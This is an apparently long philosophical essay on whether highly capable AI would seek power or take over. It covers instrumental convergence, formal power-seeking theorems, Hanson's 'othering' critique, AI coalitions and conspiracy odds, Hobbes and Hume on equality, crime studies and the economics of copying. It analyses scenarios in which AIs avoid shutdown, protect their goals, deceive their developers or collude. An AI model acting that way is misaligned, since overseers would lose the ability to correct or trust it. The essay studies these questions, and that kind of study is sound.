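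Tarsney repeats the standard illustrations. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is destroyed. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because a version of it with the goal of avoiding paperclips would make fewer. Bostrom thought that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, and that humans might be both resources and threats. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that, in trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. The proof of November 2026 did not require this, though Claude was not the single-minded agent Minsky had imagined.

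Instrumental convergence directly answers Pinker and LeCun, since an agent need not want to dominate for domination to be useful to it. It also complicates the earlier claim that capability mainly affects an agent's chance of success. Whether an aim is harmful depends partly on what the agent could do to pursue it, so greater capability can make a harmless aim dangerous. A small boy who wants every sweet in the shop, for example, is harmless because he can't get them.

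Still, something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and he might fail. An AI whose only aim was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery. Some people answer that acquiring resources would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about the superintelligence's aims.

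Other critics question the concepts in the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. He examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and argues that neither kind can support the frightening conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), deny that a rational agent will tend to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This seems to overlook that the paperclip machine still has the goal of making paperclips when it decides whether to let someone alter it. Gallow is sceptical about most of Bostrom's list but agrees with him that a rational agent will tend to protect its goals.

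### Three end states against one

Turner and colleagues investigate whether power-seeking could follow from an agent's situation alone, without human-like instincts. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. An optimal agent acts to collect the most reward over time. They leave the rewards unspecified and ask which actions would be optimal under most ways of assigning them.

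Consider an agent that faces two doors. Behind the left door is a single end state, in which the agent is off for good. The right door leads to a room with three exits, each to a different end state, and once there the agent can choose among them. Only the end state matters to it. Suppose that chance sets the reward of each of the four end states independently, using the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and

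P(right door is optimal) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4

Neither the shape of the distribution nor the nature of the end states makes a difference. Any four different rewards, say 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 6 of these, being off gets the 9, and in the other 18, a state behind the right door gets it. If the room had 99 exits, an optimal agent would choose to be off only one time in a hundred.

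Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average, across the possible assignments of reward, if it acted optimally:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the total reward from the best course of action starting in state s. R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the room with three exits has a power of 3/4. An agent that takes the right door is therefore seeking power in this sense.

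The main theorem generalises the example. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of long-run futures, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. Then for any assignment of rewards, at least as many of its permutations favour the action with the larger set as favour the action with the smaller one. It follows that agents which care about their average reward in the long run tend not to stay in any one state for ever. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state, so such agents tend to avoid it. In Turner and colleagues' example of Pac-Man without its usual scoring, most assignments of reward still make it best not to run into a ghost straight away, because dying leaves the player with one future instead of thousands.

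An action that leads to more power can nevertheless be less likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal only one time in three. This can happen because power is an average. Similarly, a ticket that pays £10 one time in three is worth more on average than a certain £1, but two times in three the £1 would have been better.

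### What the count leaves out

The figure of three in four depends on how one counts end states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most assignments of reward would send the agent to Dreamland. In the two-door case, suppose the left door leads to five end states, in each of which the agent counts sheep of a different colour. The best end state is then behind the left door five times in eight.

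Thorstad argues that if the method is sound, designers could remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. A defender could answer that a running system can bring about more kinds of future than one that is off. That is plausible, but it helps only if the agent cares about the differences between those futures, and the theorem contains no information about what any actual agent cares about.

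The right door's advantage also depends on the agent choosing the exit itself. Suppose a throw of dice picks one of the three exits instead. If the distribution of rewards is symmetric, the average of the three rewards is as likely to be below the reward for being off as above it, so the right door loses its advantage. An agent with random aims therefore has no general bias towards staying on, though it does have a bias towards being able to choose later.

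Gallow reaches a similar verdict with a different model. He concludes that if a superintelligence had randomly selected desires, we should think it no more likely than not to promote its own survival, enhance its own cognition, advance technology or acquire resources. He finds a bias only towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and having more choices later. He thinks these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

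Tarsney, responding to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), defends more of the original idea. He defines power as the ability to produce a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent that can do everything it could do before, and more, cannot be worse off by its own standards and may be better off. An agent with random aims is therefore more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If its range of possibilities grows in every direction, it will almost certainly choose that position, and will even accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it. But real choices are seldom like this, because nearly every action rules out something that another would have allowed.

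When each of two positions offers something the other lacks, an agent's choice between them may depend on its aims. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, can reliably show which of two positions an agent with unknown aims is more likely to choose. In his example, there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and then has an equal chance of each of the other three. In another, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/6. The table shows the expected value of each position for two agents.

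| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one outcome it considers bad, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the one outcome it considers good. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's aims cannot tell which power it would prefer.

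Trained agents also differ from optimal ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks an agent sees only part of its surroundings. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but do not prove it. Training also changes which aims are likely. Turner and colleagues say that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive to seek power in bad ways.

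### From keeping options to taking over

An agent that likes to keep its options open may have no interest in overthrowing anyone. Thorstad points out that power might be useful to agents with many different aims even if few of them pursue it, and that many might pursue it without going so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control of the whole world, and he thinks this is because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

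Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of their people.

One agent's power does not always come at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power limits another's only when they want different things and refuse to give way. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, but they admit that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that disempowering humanity might even reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact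 with.

The argument is stronger for an agent with a real chance of complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value could do no better than that, whatever it wanted, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, so the gaps in his rankings matter much less. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of rather little use for predicting how an agent will behave in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest cannot hope for absolute power and a bid for it is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. This supports those who say the engineers are calm about the woman because of her circumstances, since an agent that cares nothing for its colleagues might behave well in an office full of rivals but badly where nobody could stop it.

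These critics do not claim to have shown that advanced AI would be safe. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, object to sceptics who treat not understanding something about AI as a reason not to worry about it. That is a fair reply to anyone reassured by a failed proof of danger, though a failed proof is not evidence of danger either.

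### Where origin enters

The argument that a more capable agent would take control needs roughly four premises.

1. The agent is good at choosing means to its aims.
2. Control over resources and events would help it achieve those aims.
3. Its aims do not include enough concern for others to hold it back.
4. It has a good enough chance of gaining control, at a cost it would accept.

None of these four premises depends on the agent being artificial. A brilliant, indifferent human could satisfy all of them, and the agent in front of the two doors could be a person.

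People seem less alarming because their aims are not assigned at random. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, 18 make a crime his best option, the same three in four as with the doors. But nobody would infer that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, or that he was lucky not to become one, because his genes and upbringing did not make every arrangement of those values equally likely.

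Artificial origin therefore enters through premise 3, as evidence about which aims are likely, and the dispute turns on what training tends to produce.

Pessimists fear that developers will reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that seeks a cure for cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run its trials. An AI can also learn a wrong aim that coincided with the right one during training. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to seek the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

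Thorstad accepts that such errors will occur but doubts that they will be large enough to make a system dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not a threat. He also thinks that a system trained on vast amounts of human writing is much less likely to misunderstand its goal as crudely as the agent with the keys did. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This exchange shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but AI systems' behaviour when they have something to gain is better evidence.

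Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition gives us reason to expect AIs with bad aims, even without bad luck or mistakes in training. Competing companies and governments will tend to keep and copy the AI agents that get the best results. An agent with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", so it will usually do worse. Over many rapid generations, agents that deceive people, gain influence and protect themselves from shutdown could crowd out the rest, even if some developers built altruistic ones.

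Hendrycks calls the story he uses to illustrate this speculative. Its weakest point is the assumption that deceptive agents have an advantage, since a company also has good reason to get rid of an agent that deceives it, though much depends on how often the company would notice. The same pressure acts on people. A firm that always promoted whoever brought in the most money, without asking how they did it, would soon have many unscrupulous people in senior positions.

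## The comparison with a more capable person, and what human records show

Hendrycks expects competition to favour ruthless AI agents. Hanson, the economist who attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice, thinks companies will instead make their AI systems behave well, because customers can go elsewhere and the law makes firms pay for the damage their products do. He sees no good reason to fear future AIs more than future human beings.

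### The charge of othering

Hanson calls the greater fear of AI "othering", which means singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion or hostility because it seems dangerously different. In Quillette, he says people do this when they expect a fight or see a chance to dominate, and think they will do better by refusing to trade or negotiate with the outsiders. He thinks the last few centuries show that trading with enemies usually works better than trying to isolate or destroy them.

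Before settling on this explanation, Hanson recorded more than a dozen conversations with people on various sides of the debate, which he summarises in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. He found that those who felt most partial to humans also tended to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, much alike and good at organising a revolt, and they put less value on whatever AIs might experience. People who are partial to their own race or nation hold a similar set of opinions about outsiders. Hanson argues that it would be puzzling for these views to occur together unless partiality caused them.

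There are other possible explanations, though. Someone who decides on technical grounds that training cannot reliably control an AI's aims will expect several bad traits at once, even if they feel no special loyalty to humans. One reader of Hanson's essay suggested that Hanson pictures AIs with values of their own, while many of his opponents picture a mindless process of optimisation, like a swarm of tiny machines that replicates without valuing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are more frightened than almost anyone, don't fit the bundle either, because they care about the welfare of minds that run on silicon.

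Hanson's case for treating AIs like people starts from the jobs they will do. Companies will design AIs to fit roles that humans have shaped, so he expects the AIs to think and act roughly as humans do. They may behave strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it, but he says humans may do the same. People already deal with this by testing one another and watching more closely when circumstances change quickly.

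Hanson also denies that kindness is the main reason people live in peace. Working adults could, in principle, band together to kill retired people and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because getting away with it once would make it easier for another group to do the same to them. Law and rivalry could restrain AIs in the same way, even if the AIs cared about no one.

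The example of the retired favors Hanson's argument, however. Many workers have retired parents, and most expect to retire one day, so mistreating retirees would set a precedent against their future selves. An AI will never become an old human, so Hanson's point about precedents applies to it only if it expects to be weak at some time, perhaps when a newer model replaces it.

Hanson expects our descendants to become very unlike us even without AI. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he thinks reason had only a modest influence on the changes. Genetic engineering and other technologies could speed up such changes. Later generations will be more capable than earlier ones, will take over their positions, and might rob or kill them. So he asks why anyone should worry more when the descendants are AIs.

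He means "descendants" almost literally. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of people code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, AIs that share human love, law and laughter will pass them on. He says the fear of strange and powerful rivals is an evolved instinct, but natural selection does not favour turning it against one's own descendants. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would stop everyone from leaving Earth in case the future inhabitants of space came to dominate and killed everyone at home.

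What natural selection favours is a poor guide to what people should do, since by that standard couples who chose to have no children would be making a moral mistake. Hanson also allows that once Earth people and space people both exist, each might sensibly take its own side. Many people alive today may well be contemporaries of very capable AIs as well as their ancestors, and even a parent can have reason to fear a violent son.

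When Hanson wrote this, he thought AIs were at least decades away from replacing humans in most job tasks, and he expected mostly gradual change. Progress in 2026 makes his timeline less reliable, but the charge of othering does not depend on it.

### Which differences justify fear

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly as follows.

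1. Worried people fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they think AIs are likelier to murder, overthrow governments and seize property, and likelier to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are no likelier than future humans to do these things or to have such values.
3. So the greater fear is an arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith thinks that nearly everything depends on step 2, because some differences clearly warrant fear. He imagines a man called Bob who, unlike most people, doesn't mind murdering. If Bob gains a lot of power, parents may reasonably hold their babies close and try to control him. Carlsmith writes that liberal tolerance "has never been a blank check". He accepts that people have often mistaken harmless differences for differences like Bob's, and he wants them to be very wary of doing it again.

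He also notes that even the usual objections to racism and sexism appeal to something people share, such as their humanity or their ability to feel. Few people object to treating different things differently. They eat apples and own laptops, so they need to explain why it is wrong to eat babies or own slaves. Schwitzgebel and Garza's Difference Test requires such an explanation for differences in moral status, and Carlsmith's example of Bob applies the same requirement to judgments about danger.

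Carlsmith finds Hanson's own defence of step 2 weak. A system could fit well into the human economy without having humanlike values. A con man working as a bookkeeper does the job well until he has the passwords to the accounts. The AI system at the engineering firm writes tactful letters to the planning office, perhaps because it cares about the planning officers, or perhaps only because its training rewarded tact.

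He also doubts that the law would continue to protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power, meaning the means of physical force. Legal threats ordinarily work because somebody stronger than the offender can enforce them, as when police outnumber a bank robber. If the police, the army and the power stations all depended on AI systems, a court could enforce an order against those systems only with the help of some of them. Some might help, since AI systems with different aims might restrain one another as rival firms do, but Hanson would have to show that this was likely.

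Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the claim that future humans will differ greatly from us. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection, by modern values, but he calls the point important and uncomfortable. If human values would drift as far as an AI's might, people who care about the distant future have reason to worry about their human successors too, though no reason to worry less about AIs, and they must ask what right they have to shape their successors' values. Such drift is also a different danger from the one that frightens most people, because an AI system built in the next few years could conceivably kill people alive today, and humans born in 2300 could not, however strange their values.

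### Whether the clever would band together

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, thought it left out part of Hanson's argument. Stories about AI takeover often treat all AIs as one side, much as people tend to imagine that members of a foreign group are all alike. Barnett points out that clever people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't because they have diverse interests and don't think of themselves as a group. He expects AIs to be divided too, so that future power struggles will not simply be between AIs and humans.

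If he is right, a violent takeover would be hard for AIs for much the same reason that it is hard for humans. A conspirator has to tell others about the plan, and anyone who hears of it may report it. Suppose that each recruit has a 2% chance of informing, independently of the rest. A plot with 100 recruits then stays secret with a probability of

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

Barnett adds that an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs has no strong reason to start helping them, because it need not see itself as "an AI" in a fight against "the humans".

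The calculation assumes that the recruits decide independently, which is roughly true of people but may be false of copies of the same program. If 100 copies share the disposition that determines whether they inform, either all of them will inform or none will, and the plot will stay secret 98% of the time. This could also help the developer, who would get 100 reliable informers by training one. Barnett objects to treating copies as a single agent, and criticises a story by Cotra in which "Alex" refers to both one copy of a model and the whole coalition. He has a point, since copies with different tasks and information could come into conflict.

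Another reader, Nick K., replied that Barnett was assuming there would be many robustly aligned AIs, whose aims would reliably match what their makers intended. Without that assumption, Nick K. thought, AIs might not form a single coalition, but the result could look much the same to humans. Two rival armies, for example, can destroy a village by fighting over it.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett compares AIs with genetically engineered humans, who he expects would be cleverer than other people and would largely work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing the government. This is plausible, but engineered children would have parents, friends and perhaps spouses who were not engineered, and such ties are one reason clever people do not form a faction. An AI would have comparable ties only if its training or circumstances gave it some.

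### Why an abler person is usually safe company

The engineers could feel fairly safe with the woman from the other city even if they knew nothing about her character. Hobbes claims in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks their minds are even more equal, because prudence comes from experience, which people get at the same rate. But he leaves out skill in reasoning from general rules, which he calls science. He says that very few people have it, and only in a few things. An AI system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis excels at this kind of reasoning.

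Hobbes thinks that equality by itself leads to conflict. It gives everyone hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Since neither trusts the other, each has a reason to strike first. But equality also means that nobody, "how strong or wise soever he be", is secure while the conflict lasts, so even the strongest have reason to accept a common power that can keep everyone in order. Hobbes saw no such power above kings, whom he compared to gladiators facing each other with their weapons ready.

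A firm's most gifted engineer is vulnerable to her colleagues and lives under a government much stronger than she is. Either restraint could fail to bind an AI. Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest is much less obvious when applied to a program running in several countries at once.

Hume argues in *Of Justice* that rules of justice, by which he chiefly means respect for property, exist because they are useful, and that they are useful only in certain conditions. If nature supplied everyone with unlimited goods, nobody would need to call anything their own. After a shipwreck or in a starving city, people may seize what they need to survive. The rules would also be useless if everyone were perfectly generous, or if a good man found himself among ruffians far from any government. Justice is useful in the ordinary condition between these extremes, where goods are scarce but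 people can produce more by working, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of behaving fairly.

Hume then adds a condition about power. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among us that are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and would not have to respect any claim they made to property. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them. He says our dealings with them could not be called society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

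Humans are the strong party in Hume's example, but people who fear AI imagine humans becoming the weak one. If AI systems could take whatever they liked at no risk to themselves, people would keep their homes and savings only with the AIs' permission. On Hume's account, AIs that withdrew it would not be unjust, although they might be inhumane.

This conclusion is repellent, and many philosophers reject it. A baby cannot retaliate, yet it would be unjust to steal a baby's inheritance. This is a good objection to Hume's view of what the strong owe the weak, but it is less reassuring about what the strong will do. In his one example of nations of unequal strength, Hume says that the "great superiority" of Europeans over American Indians tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood to the Indians as people stand to animals, and that they threw off the restraints of compassion as well as those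 of justice.

Another of Hume's examples is more hopeful. He writes that men, if they stay united, are physically strong enough in every country to keep women in something like slavery, but that women can commonly break up the alliance and share the rights of society, which he credits to their charm. Whatever the reason, a weaker group can sometimes gain rights because the stronger one does not stay united, and Barnett hopes for roughly the same for humans among AIs.

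A small model shows how rough equality of power, the condition in which no party can override the others without serious risk to itself, can make a selfish agent behave well. Two neighbours meet every week, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each meeting, the probability that they will meet again is d. Each neighbour cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Cooperation is in a neighbour's interest if

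3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d), which means that d ≥ 1/2

The left side is the expected total from cooperating every week. The right side is the expected total from cheating now, which earns 5 this week and 1 at every later meeting. So a neighbour who cares only about his own gain will still cooperate if the chance of meeting again is at least one half.

Now suppose that one neighbour is strong enough to take 5 every week, whatever the other does. Cooperating is worth 3 / (1 − d) to him and taking is worth 5 / (1 − d), so taking is better however likely they are to meet again. His intelligence and foresight no longer protect the other neighbour, because that neighbour can't punish him.

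### Ability, cooperation and violence

When people can punish cheating, intelligence may help them see that cooperation is in their interest. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had each group play repeated games in which players could retaliate against a partner who cheated. Where partners were likely to meet again, the groups started with similar levels of cooperation, but the high-scoring groups came to cooperate much more than the low-scoring ones. This suggests that the cleverer players were better at following a profitable strategy, not that they were kinder. Because every player could retaliate, the games are not evidence about how clever people treat those who can't.

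Cleverer people also have fewer convictions for violent crime. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the intelligence test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 to the country's register of convictions up to 2009. The men took the test for compulsory military service at about the age of 18, and it was scored on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Violent crime included offences such as homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson, but not sexual offences. Among the brothers in the data, men with no violent conviction scored 5.2 on average, against 3.8 for men with at least one.

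The researchers measured the association with a probit model, which treats the probability of a conviction as the area under one end of a bell curve. The coefficient was −0.19, so each extra point on the test moved the cut-off by 0.19 standard deviations towards a smaller area. Under the model, if a man with a particular score has a 6% chance of a violent conviction, a man who scored two points higher has a chance of about 2.7%.

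Clever men may also come from calmer or richer homes. Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and town size changed the coefficient only to −0.18. But these measures describe a childhood only crudely, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers with each other.

| Group | Men compared across families | Brothers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 |
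| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The association shrinks most for full brothers, who share the most genes and upbringing. With the coefficient of −0.10, the two extra points would lower the chance of a conviction from 6% to only about 4%. Some of the shrinkage comes from errors in the test scores, which distort comparisons between brothers more than comparisons between strangers. The researchers calculated that the test would have to be improbably unreliable for these errors to explain all of the shrinkage. They concluded that family factors account for part of the association but that most of it remains. Comparing brothers does not remove the effects of things they don't share, such as a head injury or a violent friend.

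Genes may contribute to both low cognitive scores and violence. Latvala (2014) found that sons of men with violent convictions scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than sons of men with no conviction. The gap narrowed and then disappeared as the models accounted for more of the genetic factors. So the fathers' crimes probably did not lower their sons' ability, and a common cause may also explain part of the apparent effect of low ability on violence.

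Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, examined whether the association between intelligence and offending holds at every level of ability. They compared test scores with nine measures of offending for Finnish men born in 1987. The data covered more than 20,000 men, according to *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. The relation was mostly linear, with some signs of a curve at the very lowest and very highest scores. Since the relation may already change at the top of the human range, there is little reason to assume it holds for an intelligence far beyond that range.

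These studies support the claim that people are right not to fear a colleague merely because she is capable. They are much weaker evidence about AI, partly because they count convictions, and a clever offender may avoid arrest or commit fraud instead of assault. A dishonest AI system would presumably also prefer methods that don't look like assault.

The conscripts also all lived under Swedish law, and even the cleverest could not override the state, so the data include nobody with the sort of power Hume had in mind. Clever men also tend to have more to lose from crime, since they can earn a good living legally and a prison sentence would end their careers. An AI system with no wages or career might not have this reason to obey the law.

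The men also all belonged to one species, with broadly similar needs and attachments. Even within a species, ability can be a poor guide to how violent two groups are. Men and women have about the same average intelligence, but men commit most violent crime. People and AI systems may also differ in much more than ability.

### Equal minds and unequal force

In some historical conflicts, no government had authority over both sides. In 1835 several hundred Māori from two tribes of New Zealand's North Island sailed to the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori, who lived there, shared their Polynesian ancestry and had been separated from them for only a few centuries. The newcomers had muskets and years of experience in tribal warfare. The Moriori probably outnumbered them, and some wanted to fight, but their council decided to keep an old law against killing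 and offer peace. The invaders killed many of the Moriori and enslaved most of the others.

Nobody has good reason to think that the invaders were more intelligent than the Moriori. Muskets made the conquest easier but do not alone explain why the invaders wanted it. Stronger tribes had been putting pressure on them at home, and under their custom conquest gave a right to land. Moriori law had kept the peace among islanders who all accepted it, but it left them almost defenceless against people who did not. Sharing ancestry with the invaders did not protect them. This case is a problem for the view that a mind of human origin is safe because it is human.

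Steel, horses and guns gave the Spaniards a large advantage in battle when they conquered the Aztecs and Incas, but they owed much of their success to germs that nobody understood and to quarrels that had begun before they arrived. When Hernán Cortés took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521, most of his soldiers were local allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Smallpox, which the Europeans had brought, had already killed many of the city's defenders and their emperor. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men, soon after Atahualpa had won a civil war against his brother.

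These conquests pose a difficulty for Barnett. As he expects, the peoples of the Americas did not unite as Americans against the Europeans, and the Tlaxcalans had good reason to regard the Aztecs as the greater danger. But these divisions allowed a small party of Europeans to win. The Spanish crown later rewarded the Tlaxcalans with privileges, but it ruled them too. In a conflict with humans and AIs on both sides, the humans on the winning side could likewise end up dependent on allies much stronger than themselves.

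Unequal power does not always end this way. Many weak countries live safely beside strong ones, though historians write more about conquests than about quiet borders. France could easily occupy Monaco, but it has little to gain by doing so, and other governments and many French voters would object. The people who invaded the Moriori had no such objections to fear.

### Tolerance between unequal persons

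Tolerance should arguably extend to any person, whatever that person is made of. If rational and peaceful aliens landed on Earth, they and humans would have similar moral and self-interested reasons to leave each other alone. Humans and a superintelligent AI that was a person would seem to have the same reasons, but the self-interested ones depend on each side being able to hurt or help the other. If humans could not hurt or help the AI, it would have only moral reasons to tolerate them, and would act on those only if its aims included enough concern for others.

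Goodwill might not be enough either, because an AI person could have a nature so different from ours that we could not live peacefully in the same place. Neighbours who wish each other well still conflict if one needs the valley dry and the other needs it flooded. Beings that don't eat or breathe might see little point in preserving farmland or clean air, unless they cared about those who do. Separate territories could solve some of these problems. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have needs that conflict with ours in this way.

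Humans might also be the first to be intolerant. Hanson warns in Quillette that AIs capable of resenting slavery could revolt against it, causing "great death and destruction". He thinks the main danger is that people will refuse to free AIs out of fear. Freeing them would cost their owners little, he argues, because easy copying would keep AI wages near subsistence. Hobbes similarly describes people who would be content to live quietly but attack each other because they can't be sure of each other's intentions.

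But whether it is safe to free a powerful AI system depends on what the system would do with its freedom. A firm takes a similar risk when it hires a stranger. The woman from the other city didn't have to prove her good intentions before the partners hired her, because they could still dismiss her if they had misjudged her.

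## Economic models of scarcity and copying

The partners could hire the woman from the other city, but there is only one of her. She does the work of about ten of her colleagues, so if the town has enough work for sixty ordinary engineers, hiring her leaves enough for fifty others. Six copies of an equally able AI system could do all of it, and a firm could add a seventh without waiting the years a person takes to grow up.

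One argument from scarcity is that able people are rare and nobody can copy them, which limits how far any of them can displace everyone else, whereas an able AI could be as plentiful as the computers that run it. The other is that land, energy and materials are limited, so any two populations that need them may end up competing, however well they behave. Copying brings that competition sooner, but human populations have long competed for farmland without it. Hume thought moderate scarcity was one of the conditions that make justice useful.

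Neither argument assumes that anyone has sinister aims. A copy needs only enough electricity to keep running, not the general drive to acquire resources that instrumental convergence predicts.

### How copying sets a wage

Hanson's claim that easy copying would keep AI wages near subsistence follows from supply and demand. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by running another. Each extra copy competes with the rest, and the wage falls until the profit is gone. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage of a copied human mind would then cover only the cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the same type of job.

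Suppose that hardware costs £1 an hour and that training a mind as a structural engineer costs £1 million, which the owner recovers over 10,000 hours of each copy's work. Training adds £100 to the hourly cost if there is one copy but only 10p if there are 1,000, so competition can push the wage down to about £1.10. No human engineer could live on that, however skilled.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that copying could let digital minds multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans do in centuries. They expect wages to fall towards what a machine needs to subsist as natural resources become the limit, and this may be too little to keep a human alive. Digital minds may also need less energy to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving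 120 months of life instead of one.

### What each copy is owed

If the copies have moral status, they compete with people for help as well as for work. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 people a basic income of £1,000 a month each. If 999,000 digital minds join with an equal claim and the fund stays the same size, everyone gets £1 a month. Shulman and Bostrom think that sharing out the money according to how much good it does would favour the digital minds even more, because they are so cheap to support.

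Schwitzgebel and Garza consider what they call the objection from duplicability, which holds that AIs may not deserve equal concern because they don't have fragile, unique lives. If someone destroys an AI, a backup with the same memories can replace it. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that it should be possible to make an AI as unique and fragile as a human being, so the objection doesn't defeat their argument that some possible AIs deserve human-like consideration.

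Schwitzgebel and Garza are less sure about AIs that really are easy to copy. If one being splits into five, each with all its memories, and one of the five dies ten minutes later, that seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. It might therefore be reasonable to give dangerous jobs to beings that can split beforehand. But an artificial twin of an eighty-year-old woman might have a thousand years left to live when she has ten, which arguably makes the twin's death the greater loss. They find no general reason to value AI lives less.

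The objection does little to protect the fund. It is most plausible for copies that split a few minutes ago, but copies that have lived apart for ten years have different memories and perhaps different friends, and each needs its own electricity.

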